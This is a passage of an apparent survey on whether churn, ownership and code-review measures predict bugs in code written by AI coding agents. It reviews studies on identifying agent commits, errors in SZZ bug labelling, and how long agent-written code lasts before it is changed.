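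McIntosh and colleagues estimated that low review coverage is associated with up to two additional bugs. They varied the coverage of a hypothetical component while keeping every other variable at its median. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted at least one bug when coverage was below 60% and two when it was below 6%. In VTK, it predicted one bug below 29%. They rounded every positive fraction up, so a prediction of 0.1 bugs counts as one and a prediction of 1.1 counts as two. The real differences may be much smaller than these whole numbers.

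Some of the effect in Qt 5.0.0 may also come from how some of the code was first developed. Nine of the components with many bugs belonged to a serial port subsystem, where review coverage never exceeded 10%. Its developers had started it before Qt adopted Gerrit, in an experimental area with loose rules. Missing reviews may have let bugs through, but the code was probably also less mature.

For participation, McIntosh and colleagues kept only the components with complete coverage, which left too few in VTK to analyse. They used three measures:

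- **No discussion.** Nobody except the author commented. Comments from automatic testing tools don't count. This was significant in all three remaining releases, and when more than 71% of a component's changes had no discussion, the Qt models predicted at least two bugs.
- **Haste.** Approval came faster than a reading speed of 200 lines an hour would allow. This was significant only in Qt 5.1.0.
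- **Self-approval.** Only the author approved the change. This was significant only in Qt 5.0.0, where a share of 84% or more went with a prediction of five bugs.

The second main estimate, up to five additional bugs from low participation, comes from self-approval. McIntosh and colleagues note that a change approved only by its author has essentially had no review, yet their coverage measure counts it as reviewed. If coverage means approval by a human other than the author, the study's largest estimate is a result about coverage. Discussion predicts bugs more consistently than self-approval does, but its estimates are lower, at two or three bugs.

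The number of minor contributors was significant in all these regressions, and leaving it out worsened the fit far more than leaving out review coverage. This appears to support Bird and colleagues' findings with open-source data, but the number of minor contributors may again be a proxy for the total number of authors, which the team had removed from all the models because it overlapped too much with other measures.

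### The reanalysis by Krutauz and colleagues

McIntosh and colleagues extended the work a year later in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, which added reviewer expertise and reported that all three aspects of review were linked to quality. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the extended study in *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* and applied the same method to another project. Their results were unstable, and models without review measures fitted the data at least as well as models with them. The strongest predictors were earlier bugs, size and authorship.

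They then used Bayesian networks, which represent variables as points and draw an arrow wherever one depends directly on another. The networks had no direct arrow from the review measures to bugs after release. The two were linked indirectly, since changes without discussion tended to be in files with many earlier bugs, and those files tended to have more bugs after release.

Suppose a file has had a dozen bugs, and its maintainers are so used to patching it that they approve each new fix without comment. The file will probably have more bugs in the next release. A study that looked only at review discussion would find that a lack of discussion predicts bugs, even though it would add little to a prediction based on the earlier bugs. McIntosh and colleagues controlled for earlier bugs, but when predictors overlap this much, small changes in the data or the model can make one look more important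 and another less.

The reanalysis is good evidence that review coverage adds little to a prediction based on bug history and size, but much weaker evidence that review fails to catch bugs. A project that reviews 98% of its changes has hardly any unreviewed code for comparison. Teams may also review their riskiest code most carefully, which would make review look less effective than it is. Local practice matters too, as the same measures of coverage and participation had no relationship with bugs at Sony Mobile.

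### Counting reviewers as owners

Measuring ownership by commits leaves out what people learn from reading each other's changes. Suppose Chi, who made only one of the 40 commits in the earlier example, also reviewed 25 of the others. She would still count as a minor contributor, although she may know the file better than Ben. In a 2016 study of six releases of Qt and OpenStack, Thongtanunam and colleagues addressed this by counting reviews as a form of ownership.

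Between 67% and 86% of the developers involved in a module had reviewed changes to it but written none, so counting commits missed them. They accounted for 21% to 39% of the module's reviews. Measures of ownership that included reviewing were related to software quality, and modules were more likely to have bugs after release when a larger share of their reviewers lacked expertise. Including reviews fits the original explanation of ownership better than counting commits alone, because quality should depend on whether the people handling the code understand it. The result on expertise may also explain why coverage is such a weak signal, since a review by someone who doesn't know the module raises coverage as much as a review by its main author.

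### What the explanations assume about people

The argument for ownership is that commits record learning, because each change teaches a developer something about the code that they still remember a month later. Greiler and colleagues cite research by Mockus on how much effort developers put into mental models of their code, which they rarely write down. This argument assumes an author with a lasting memory, but an agent may start each task without any memory of earlier ones.

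An owner is also supposed to look after the code by answering questions, checking other people's changes and writing tests. That depends on the owner staying with the project and feeling responsible for it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) summarises research from before coding agents, which found that developers fixed about half of their own bugs, mostly because they felt responsible for their own code, by their own account. Coordination problems are less specific to people, because if 30 contributors make different assumptions about how a component works, their changes can conflict whether people or agents wrote them.

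Authors submit a change when they believe it is ready, but a second person may notice mistakes they overlooked. For review to prevent a bug, the reviewer has to read the change, understand enough of the surrounding code to recognise the mistake and point it out, and the author then has to correct it. Review coverage measures only whether a review took place, not whether these steps happened.

Any competent checker, including a program, could do this if it didn't share the author's blind spots. A second human usually has somewhat different training and experience from the author, which automatically gives some of that independence. The measures of participation are more closely tied to people. The limit of 200 lines an hour comes from research on human reviewers, and a comment is evidence of attention because a person seldom writes a useful one without reading the code.

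## Identifying AI-written code and tracing bugs to it

To find out whether churn, ownership and review coverage still predict bugs in agent code, researchers need to know which changes an agent wrote and which introduced a bug. Git doesn't reliably record either, so researchers infer both from traces. Mistakes in either label can hide a real difference between agent and human code or suggest a false one.

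### The traces that agents leave

Some agents commit from their own accounts. More often, as *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes, the agent runs Git on the developer's behalf. The developer then appears as the author, and the only sign of the agent may be a co-author line.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace left by AI coding agents and checked 495 of the matches by hand. The table gives the precision of each search.

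| Trace | Example | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | An email address that belongs to the agent | 100% | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | "Generated by Replit", or a co-author line for Claude | 75% | 91% |
| Suffix on the author's name | "(aider)" | 79% | 87% |
| Configuration file | `CLAUDE.md` | Not checked | 92% |

A configuration file shows only that someone set up the project for an agent. Of the 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file, 64% also had a commit with a Claude marker.

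Identifying agent commits with high precision is fairly easy. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports a manual check of 500 commits that matched on author or co-author names, and all 500 were correctly identified. But such a check can't reveal the agent commits that the search missed. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining the bot account with text in commit messages, and the bot account alone found only 3.3% of them. The true total is unknown because nobody has a complete list.

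The mix of agents researchers find also depends on whether they search pull requests or commits. AIDev contains 814,522 pull requests by Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. For Claude Code, the numbers are 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. The choice can also change what kind of work a single agent seems to do. Among Devin's contributions with a recognisable type, 45% of pull requests added features and 27% fixed bugs, compared with 21% and 46% of direct commits. An agent that mostly fixes bugs will work on different files from one that mostly adds features, so the search method could affect any later comparison of bug rates.

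### How the traces disappear

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its co-author line with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its line off. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. A drop in marked commits may therefore reflect a new default rather than less use of the agent.

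Codex is the most important gap. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that its commits appear under the developer's GitHub login and that fewer than 2% carry any marker. AIDev can still identify Codex pull requests by their branch names, but a commit-level analysis would count nearly all of Codex's work as human, so Takerngsaksiri and colleagues left Codex out of theirs.

Other agents can leave the same gap when they run on a developer's own computer. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project that used agents to write a computer-checked proof. The early sessions used the developers' Git credentials and added no markers. Only 28.4% of the project's 2,778 commits name an agent, and the history doesn't show how many of the others an agent wrote.

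Merging can also remove markers. Many projects squash a pull request, combining its commits into one. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) explains that the new commit may lose the co-author lines, depending on how the project composes the commit message. Khosravani and Mockus say Codex nearly vanishes from the commit record because of squashing, though the figure of under 2% suggests that most of its commits had no marker in the first place.

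### Silent and disclosed agents

In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) measured how many agent pull requests an ordinary search misses. They studied infrastructure code, the files that set up servers, networks and permissions. They called an agent *disclosed* if its own account opened the pull request or its signature appeared in the pull request's metadata. They called it *silent* if neither was true but at least one commit contained an agent's marker. They also separated out automation bots such as Dependabot, which updates a project's libraries.

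Of the 349,156 pull requests, 57.1% came from humans, 31.8% from automation bots, 8.0% from silent agents and 3.1% from disclosed agents. In May 2026, agents accounted for 8,057 pull requests, of which at most about 1,300 were disclosed. The true number of agent pull requests is probably higher, because those from agents that left no trace were counted as human.

Pull requests from disclosed agents are also unrepresentative of agent pull requests as a whole. Projects merged silent-agent pull requests 4.0 percentage points less often than human ones in the same repositories, and disclosed-agent pull requests 10.4 points less often. They merged Copilot's work 86.6% of the time when a developer pushed its commits and 70.3% of the time when Copilot opened the pull request. Developers may have checked the work before pushing it, or reviewers may be stricter with visible agent work. Either way,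 results for disclosed agents may not apply to the larger silent group.

AIDev's human comparison group has a similar problem. According to *AgenTag* (2026), at least 5% of the group's pull requests mention help from an agent. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) checked 200 pull requests from the group and estimated that 5.5% showed undetected AI work, in the code or the description, and that automation bots opened 21%. The bots matter less in line-level analysis, because they contributed only 676 of the 378,756 lines counted as human in the study.

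Software can recognise some unmarked agent commits from their style, but not accurately enough to correct the labels. Horikawa and colleagues removed the agent markers from 7.8 million commits and trained models to tell agents' commits from humans'. The best AUC was 0.859, but because agents had written only 5.9% of the commits, at most a third of the commits the models flagged were by agents. Some of the apparent mistakes may be unmarked agent commits, so the real precision could be higher. The models relied mostly on the size of the change and the length of the commit message. The median message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for humans, so a developer could remove much of the evidence by shortening the message.

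### The audit of 325 pull requests

Agent labels can also credit an agent with human work, since a developer may push commits to an agent's pull request. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) audited a random sample of 325 merged agent pull requests from AIDev. The first author read the commits and judged who had made the substantive changes. A second rater independently labelled 100 of the pull requests, and the two raters' agreement had a kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

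| Who made the substantive changes | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | 218 | 67.1% |
| The agent and a human | 71 | 21.8% |
| Only a human | 20 | 6.2% |
| Unclear | 16 | 4.9% |

Among the audited pull requests used in the main study, the agent had made substantive changes in 98.4% of those from Devin but 82.8% of those from the other four agents. The audit is probably least certain for Codex, because its commits look like the developer's own.

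To see how these errors affect a comparison, suppose that 12% of agent changes and 8% of human changes really introduce a bug, a difference of 4 percentage points. If we leave out the unclear cases and assume that a human wrote half of each mixed pull request, about 18% of the "agent" code is human. For the "human" code, we use the estimate that 5.5% came from an AI tool.

measured agent rate = 0.82 × 12% + 0.18 × 8% = 11.3%

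measured human rate = 0.945 × 8% + 0.055 × 12% = 8.2%

The measured difference is 3.1 points, so almost a quarter of the real one has disappeared. In general:

measured difference = true difference × (1 − human share of "agent" code − agent share of "human" code)

If undisclosed agents had written 40% of the "human" code, the measured difference would be only 1.7 points. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence when much of a project's agent use is undisclosed.

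The formula assumes that mislabelled code is typical of whoever really wrote it, which may be false. If developers step in mainly when an agent is struggling, the mixed pull requests will contain the hardest work, and the error could go in either direction. Rahman and colleagues repeated their main comparison without the pull requests that the audit had labelled human, and the result barely changed. They got a similar estimate using only the 136 pull requests that the audit credited entirely to the agent, but it was too uncertain to settle the question.

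### Errors in labelling bugs

SZZ attributes a bug to the last commit that changed the lines its fix repairs, so it can miss a cause that lies elsewhere. For example, a developer may rename a function and forget to update a call to it in another file. The fix changes the call, so SZZ traces the call's history and never reaches the commit that renamed the function. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the Linux kernel in which the commits that caused and fixed the bug had no files in common in over 13% of cases. SZZ can also attribute a bug to harmless tidying, or trace unrelated edits that a developer included in the fix.

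These errors might affect agent and human commits differently. In Barrak and colleagues' data, the median silent-agent pull request changed 302 lines, compared with 71 for humans. Because SZZ is biased against large changes, it probably attributes bugs wrongly to agent commits more often than to human ones.

Coding agents can also trace bugs. Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code 79 bug fixes in Java projects and asked it to find the commits that introduced the bugs, without telling it how to search. It usually read through the commit history first and then examined promising changes. Its F1 was 0.771, compared with 0.696 for the best existing method. Some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the test data, and its F1 rose to 0.938 after the team rebuilt the dataset. The team found those errors by examining Claude Code's failures, so the corrections may favour it somewhat.

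SZZ also requires identifying which commits are bug fixes. In their follow-up study, Rahman and colleagues tested keyword rules and three language models on 618 commits that a person had sorted into four kinds of maintenance. The keyword rules agreed with the human labels at a kappa of only 0.38. The language models, alone or combined, reached 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as the 0.68 between two people. For example, the rules classed a commit whose message began "fix: update PHP SDK code style" as a bug fix, while two of the three models classed it as an improvement to working code.

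Keyword rules suggested that developers modify Devin's code for different reasons than they modify human code, but this difference did not appear with any of the language models used as classifiers. Keywords work better for the simpler question of whether a commit is a fix. Khosravani and Mockus's rules had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.82 on a sample of 288 commits.

Attribution markers can also cause errors in the bug labels. Rahman and colleagues found in *Will It Survive?* that a rule identifying security work by searching for "auth" anywhere in a commit message also matches "Co-authored-by". When the rules matched only whole words, they classified 3.9% of the commits that modified agent code and 3.5% of those that modified human code as testing or security work. When they also matched parts of words, those shares rose to 29.7% and 18.8%.

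Studies that look for follow-up fixes without SZZ need similar care. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first counted a later pull request as a possible fix if it was labeled a fix and edited one of the same files within 30 days. By this rule, 22.9% of merged agent pull requests had a possible fix. The share fell to 4.5% after people and a language model checked whether each possible fix repaired something that the earlier pull request introduced.

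### Unequal time for bugs to appear

Agent code is mostly recent, so its bugs have had less time to surface. Suppose that 20% of both agent and human changes contain a bug, and that users find half of the remaining bugs every six months. Human code that is a year old will have a recorded bug rate of 15%, while agent code that is three months old will have a rate of about 6%, even though both are equally likely to contain a bug.

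One remedy is to follow every change for the same length of time. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used 30 days and dropped any pull request merged too late to be followed for that long, which removed 67 of the 130 Claude Code pull requests. A longer period would catch more of the bugs that take time to appear, but it would also exclude more of the recent changes, so the results would describe older agents.

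Survival analysis can use incomplete histories because it counts each line as unmodified only up to the last day researchers could observe it. Rahman and colleagues followed every line for at least five months from its own merge date, so lines can be compared at the same age, even though they reached that age on different dates. The median merge date was 9 April 2025 for human pull requests and 18 June for the agents other than Devin, so a rush of changes before an autumn release would have affected those agents' lines at a younger age than the human lines.

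Missing data can make recent code even harder to judge. Khosravani and Mockus estimate that their archive lacks between 15% and 46% of the commits made after the period they studied, so the last change recorded before a bug fix is often not the actual last change.

### What a usable record of authorship would contain

The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request with 8,770 new lines because it looked AI-generated. The contributor replied that they had used AI only for autocompletion. Horikawa and colleagues use the case to show that the available evidence can't settle such a dispute.

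A usable record would have to distinguish changes made without an agent from changes where nobody recorded whether an agent took part, since the two currently look the same. It would name the agent and its model version, because a study that pools several versions can't show whether the newer ones write safer code. Claude Code's co-author line has included a model name such as claude-opus-4 (*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, 2026). The record should also identify the person who directed the agent, and separate agents from bots that only update libraries.

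It would also need to show how much the agent contributed. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a project, picoclaw, that asks contributors to label their work as fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. These categories are better than a yes-or-no label, but the audit's mixed pull requests suggest recording the agent's share for each commit, or even each line, so that a person's later edits aren't attributed to the agent.

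Horikawa and colleagues recommend that agents record their involvement when they commit, because later detection can't recover what someone has removed. Khosravani and Mockus propose a standard line in the commit message, similar to the "Signed-off-by" line that many projects already require. Hosting sites would have to preserve this line when they squash a pull request. Developers may not want to disclose agent work if they expect reviewers to reject it more often, so a record that tools write by default would probably be more complete than a voluntary one. It would still miss code that someone copied from a chat window.

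## Observational studies of how soon agent code is changed

Much of the worry that AI-written code soon needs rewriting comes from GitClear, a company that sells tools for analysing Git histories. Its best-known report, *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), classified 153 million lines changed from 2020 to 2023, taken from paying customers and popular open-source projects. Two-week churn rose from 3.3% to 5.5% over the period. Harding and Kloster described churned lines as work that was incomplete or wrong when its author pushed it, and expected churn to pass 7% in 2024.

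GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million lines. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) quotes that report's churn rates for 2023 and 2024. GitClear's slides for an October 2025 talk, *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI*, compare 2022 with 2025.

| Release | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
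| January 2024 report | 3.3% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 7.1% (projected) | |
| 2025 report | | | | 4.5% | 5.7% | |
| October 2025 talk | | | 3.3% | | | 5.1% |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 differ between releases, perhaps because GitClear drew on different repositories, so comparing years within a single release is safer. Churn rose in all three releases, for example by 27% from 2023 to 2024 and by 55% from 2022 to 2025. It never reached the projected 7.1%, which a GPT-4 model produced by fitting a curve to four yearly figures. The latest analysis covers 623 million changes up to 2026. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev for *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) that churn had increased "only somewhat".

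These rates are totals for whole repositories, and GitClear had no labels showing which lines AI wrote. Harding and Kloster instead assumed that Copilot's prevalence was 0% in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023, and found a correlation of 0.98 between prevalence and churn. With three data points, almost anything that rose steadily over those years would correlate highly with churn. Robbes and colleagues object that without traces of actual use, GitClear can't separate Copilot's effect from other causes. GitClear also has a commercial interest in the result, since the 2024 report recommends analytics tools such as its own for detecting the problem. That is a good reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

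GitClear has one analysis that does measure AI use. Harding (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, used data from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code to group 2,172 developer-weeks by how heavily the developer used AI. Regular users churned 87 lines a week, compared with 9 for non-users, which Harding describes as a ninefold difference. But regular users also produced 4.2 times as much on his combined measure of output, so their churn relative to output was only about 2.2 times as high.

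Even the smaller ratio may mostly reflect who uses AI and when. Harding suggests that heavy users are more often senior engineers or work at startups, and that people turn to AI in weeks when they are already writing a lot of code. He found that regular users' output had grown by about 25% from a year earlier, a small fraction of the gap between them and non-users. If who uses AI and when explains most of the gap in output, it could also explain much of the gap in churn.

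### Churn before and after projects mention AI

An independent test requires the date when each project began using AI. Xiao and colleagues took this date from developers' statements, such as a commit message or code comment that credits ChatGPT or Copilot. They searched 14,785 established projects on GitHub and found such statements in 156. After excluding five projects that prohibited AI tools, they calculated churn by GitClear's definition for the 360 days before and after the first mention.

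Churn by lines fell significantly in 87 of the 151 repositories and rose significantly in 33. Among the changes of at least medium size, 49 were decreases and 15 were increases. This doesn't show that AI reduced churn, because many projects slow down as they mature, and developers who commit less often have fewer chances to rework a line within two weeks.

Xiao and colleagues therefore also used a regression discontinuity design. For each repository, they fitted one trend to weekly churn before the first mention and another after it, then tested whether the level or slope changed between them. Of the 149 repositories with enough data, only 30 had a significant result for churn measured in lines, 15 upwards and 15 downwards. Chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5% threshold. Some projects may therefore have changed when they adopted AI, but not in a consistent direction. The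 results were similar with shorter periods and with the release dates of Copilot and ChatGPT as the cutoff.

Churn may depend on the type of task. Of 84 projects where developers had used AI to generate material such as code or tests, nine had a significant rise in churn by lines and six had a significant fall. Xiao and colleagues conclude that generation is more prone to rework than other uses of AI, but a difference of three projects is weak evidence.

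Their levels of line churn are also puzzling, averaging 0.68 over all commits before the first mention and 0.50 afterwards. If these are shares, developers reworked at least half of all lines within two weeks, about ten times GitClear's rate under the same definition. The two methods must count something differently. But comparisons within a repository use the same method throughout, so the lack of a general increase is more trustworthy than the levels.

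The study also has little to do with agents. Xiao and colleagues collected their projects in February 2024 and searched only for mentions of ChatGPT and Copilot, which at the time mostly suggested code for a person to accept or paste. A project may have used these tools long before anyone mentioned them, and the first mention may concern something as minor as a translated text. The study gives good reason to doubt that early AI tools raised churn everywhere, but it provides little evidence about repositories where an agent writes most of the changes.

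### Following lines after merging

AIDev allows a more direct test, because it labels the pull requests that agents opened. In the revised version of *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tested what they call the disposable code hypothesis, that projects merge agent code quickly and soon modify or delete it. They followed each of 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source repositories until a later commit changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025.

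The studies compared agent lines only with human lines in the same repository, because an agent used mostly in fast-moving projects would otherwise appear to write short-lived code. They also adjusted for pull request size and excluded third-party and automatically generated files, which projects often replace all at once.

When every pull request counted equally, developers modified agent-written lines at a 17% lower rate than human-written lines (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). By the end of 2025, later commits had modified 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines. When every line counted equally, the difference in rates was not statistically significant (hazard ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20).

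The paper explains why the weighting matters with an imaginary repository that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody ever modifies. If each line counts equally, developers modified 91% of the human code (10,000 of 10,990 lines), and it looks short-lived. If each pull request counts equally, the figure is 1%, and the code looks very stable.

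A single pull request supplied 41.6% of Devin's lines, so it heavily influences any average that weights lines equally. Developers modified 38.0% of Devin's code when pull requests were weighted equally, but 23.6% when lines were weighted equally.

Weighting pull requests equally suits a reviewer who wants to know what to expect from the next agent pull request. Counting lines may suit someone estimating the total amount of rewriting, but the result then depends heavily on what happened to a few enormous changes. The disposable code hypothesis predicts that agent code is modified sooner, but Rahman and colleagues did not find this for agent code as a whole under either weighting.

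The difference also took time to appear. The table gives the hazard ratios for each period, with pull requests weighted equally. "Supervised agents" are Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which mostly work on tasks that a developer starts and reviews. Devin's makers market it as a more autonomous engineer that takes tasks from a team.

| Time since merging | All agents | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
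| First 14 days | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| 14 to 90 days | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| After 90 days | 0.65 | 0.47 |

Agent and human lines changed at about the same rate in the first two weeks, the period GitClear uses. In that time, later commits modified 8.3% of supervised agents' lines, 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of human lines. These shares are higher than GitClear's churn rates partly because Rahman and colleagues counted any edit, even of one character, while GitClear counted only lines that developers reverted or substantially revised.

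The two measurements also start at different times. GitClear counts from when a developer pushes code to the repository, which may be well before the merge, so some of its churn could be rework during code review. Rahman and colleagues count from the merge and exclude code that reviewers rejected. Agents' first drafts could therefore need more rework than people's, even if merged agent code is as stable as merged human code.

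The overall difference is small in practice. Over the first 150 days, agent lines stayed unmodified only 2.2 days longer on average than human lines, which was not significant. Some of the difference comes from which files agents work in. Supervised agents put 35.6% of their lines in test files, compared with 24.1% for humans, and developers modify test lines less often. Adjusting for each file's history and whether it contained tests raised the hazard ratio from 0.83 to 0.88.

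The supervised agents' later merge dates could explain more of the difference. When Rahman and colleagues compared only pull requests merged in the same repository and month, the supervised agents' hazard ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.96. That estimate is imprecise (interval 0.74 to 1.24) because few repositories merged both supervised-agent and human pull requests in the same month. Still, it suggests that supervised agents' code may not last longer than human code.

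The results for supervised agents mostly reflect Copilot and Codex, which contributed 980 of the 1,055 pull requests and had hazard ratios of 0.75 and 0.69. The hazard ratios for Claude Code and Cursor were 1.66 and 1.81, which would mean that developers changed these agents' code much sooner, but the estimates are very imprecise because they are based on 31 and 44 pull requests. The study provides almost no evidence about Claude Code and none about agents released since August 2025.

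### How measurement choices change the result

Other researchers have followed merged agent code and reached different conclusions. Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines lasted longer than those of every agent over periods of up to three weeks. Kraishan found fewer follow-up changes to code from Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor than to human code, while code from Codex and Devin had about as many as human code. Xia and Miller followed lines in 182 repositories and found no significant difference in how soon agent and human code was changed (hazard ratio 1.11).

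In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026), Rahman and colleagues investigated how much such results depend on measurement. Using the lines from their earlier study, they varied nine choices:

- how to follow a line through later commits
- which files to leave out
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
- what counts as a modification
- how to classify the reason for it
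- whether to compare code within or across repositories
- how to calculate uncertainty
- how long to follow the code
- how to identify who modified it

They then combined the choices that determine the hazard ratio into 88 analyses, half for the supervised agents and half for Devin.

Estimates of how soon agent code is changed depend on how lines are tracked. One method checks whether the same text is still at the same line number. If someone adds a line at the top of a file, every line below it moves down by one and appears modified. Rahman and colleagues checked 300 lines by hand and estimated that only 36% of the modifications this method reported were real. A method that follows each line through moves and renames was right 99% of the time. On the same sample of code, using line numbers raised the share of human lines that appeared modified from 29.0% to 64.5%. It raised Devin's share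 by less, so Devin's hazard ratio fell from 1.29 to 0.99.

The definition of a modification mattered less. Rahman and colleagues tried counting only edits that changed the structure of the surrounding code, for example by adding a condition, and ignoring those that changed only names, values or formatting. This affected the size of the differences but not their direction. The stricter definition isn't necessarily better, since correcting a discount from 20% to 10% changes only a value but could fix an expensive bug.

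For supervised agents, the analysis choices changed the size of the effect but rarely its direction. Their code appeared to change significantly sooner than human code only in analyses that counted blocks of lines and tracked them by line number, the method that did very badly in the manual check. Some analyses found no significant difference; comparing all lines across repositories, for instance, gave a hazard ratio of 0.89 with an interval of 0.61 to 1.29. But significant results in favour of the supervised agents were more common than when Rahman and colleagues randomly shuffled the pull request labels, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern.

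Devin's results were much less stable. When the calculation treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses that compared code across repositories showed Devin's lines being modified significantly sooner than human lines. When Rahman and colleagues clustered the standard errors by repository, only 3 of the 22 did, no more than with shuffled labels. None of the analyses within repositories showed a difference.

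Clustering accounts for the tendency of lines in the same repository to change together. Suppose a team reformats a project that contains 20,000 of Devin's lines. Treating the lines as independent would count that one decision as 20,000 pieces of evidence that Devin's code gets modified. In one of the Devin models, clustering raised the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, from 0.008 to 0.38. The hazard ratio stayed at 0.90, but its interval widened from 0.88–0.91 to about 0.4–1.9. Developers might therefore have been modifying Devin's lines at anywhere from less than half to almost twice the rate of human lines.

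The evidence is too limited to show whether Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Only 31 repositories contained both, so the comparison within repositories could easily miss a substantial difference.

Rahman and colleagues also applied the designs of five published studies to their own data, and a single choice was enough to change the result of each. The published studies may therefore disagree partly because of their methods, though they also cover different agents and periods. Running 88 analyses makes the result for supervised agents more robust than a single analysis could, but they don't amount to 88 separate confirmations because all use the same 215 repositories. Problems with the data, such as the different merge dates, affect them all.

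### Predicting which agent-written files will change

*Will It Survive?* also tests whether change history still predicts anything when agents write code. Rahman and colleagues used information available at the merge to try to predict whether each file changed by an agent pull request would be touched by a later commit before the end of 2025.

A model with two inputs, the file's size and its number of changes in the previous three months, had an AUC of 0.78. Models that used the code's tokens (its words and names, such as `config` or `error`) reached only 0.70. The team tested every model on repositories that were not in the training data, so memorising the habits of particular projects could not raise the scores. The two-input model still did better when files from human pull requests were included, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.69 for the token models.

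This resembles the advantage of process metrics over product metrics in human code, but the token models were rather weak baselines. They counted words and short phrases and used default settings, so a current language model that reads the whole file might do better. The simple model combines size with recent changes, so its AUC doesn't show how much each contributes. In the separate survival analysis, which adjusted for the size of the pull request, lines in a file with seven recent changes had a modification rate about 17% higher than lines in a file with three.

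Predicting when a file would change was much harder. Rahman and colleagues sorted the modified files into four groups: changed within a day, a week, a month or later. Their best models had an average F1 of 0.31 across the four groups, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The number of recent changes to the file was the most useful input. The two measures of the track record of the account that opened the pull request ranked fifth and sixth of eight, a small sign that experience may be a weak predictor here.

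The models also did poorly at identifying which lines would change. Ranking lines by the token model's scores gave an AUC of 0.546, slightly below the 0.552 from ranking the longest lines first. A maintainer could therefore learn that a file will probably change again, but little about when or where. Even that prediction has limited use, because later commits changed 80% of the files.

The outcome measured throughout is whether code was modified, not whether it failed. The result shows that files that change often tend to keep doing so when agents write some of the code, but it doesn't show that agents' bugs will be in those files.

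### What churn means when rewriting is cheap

Churn could predict bugs in human code partly because rewriting takes effort. A developer who spends a day replacing last week's work usually has a reason, often that the work was wrong. If an agent can do the same rewrite in a few minutes, it may happen only because of a slight preference for different names.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious mistake, and that developers rework 60 of these within two weeks. If rewriting is laborious, they might rework only 5% of the 900 sound changes, or 45, so 57% of the reworked changes (60 of 105) would have contained a serious mistake. If rewriting becomes so easy that they rework 30% of the sound changes, or 270, that figure falls to 18% (60 of 330). The share of all changes that they rework rises from 10.5% to 33%, even though the number of serious mistakes is unchanged.

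Harding has moved somewhat towards this view since the 2024 report. He now writes that churn has many causes, including indecision about what the product should do, and that it isn't a pure signal of bad code. He also suggests that heavy users restructure more code because AI makes large changes easier. But he still considers churn the largest risk in his data, because somebody has to keep improving an agent's first version until it is tested and maintainable.

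The survival results give little evidence that easier rewriting had increased churn after merging by 2025, since agent and human lines changed at about the same rate in the first two weeks. Much of the extra rewriting may happen before the merge, or before the first commit, where Git doesn't record it. If an agent tries six versions on a developer's computer and commits only the last one, the Git history is the same as if the first attempt had succeeded.

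Low churn is ambiguous too. LeadDev reports that in GitClear's data, changes to code untouched for more than a year have fallen by 74% since 2023, while duplicated code has risen by 81%. Suppose a shop wants a student discount, and its agent writes a second pricing function instead of extending the first. Both functions may survive for years and look stable, but anyone who later changes the tax rules has to find and edit both. The low rate at which developers modified agent lines after 90 days could mean that the code was sound or that people preferred to build around it. However, Rahman and colleagues found that commits to agent and human code had broadly similar purposes, which is some evidence against hidden defects, at least within the months they observed.

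New code can look worse when teams do less maintenance on old code. Harding and Kloster reported that the share of replaced lines that were less than two weeks old rose from 64.7% in 2022 to 71.3% in 2023. Because this is a share of all replaced lines, it would rise if teams stopped revising older code, even if they reworked no more of their new code than before.

The amount of code matters as well as the churn rate. If a team goes from 10,000 changed lines a month to 40,000 and its two-week churn stays at 4%, it will rework 1,600 lines a month instead of 400. If people still have to check each rewrite, they will have four times as much to read.

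## Observational studies of bugs and fixes in agent code

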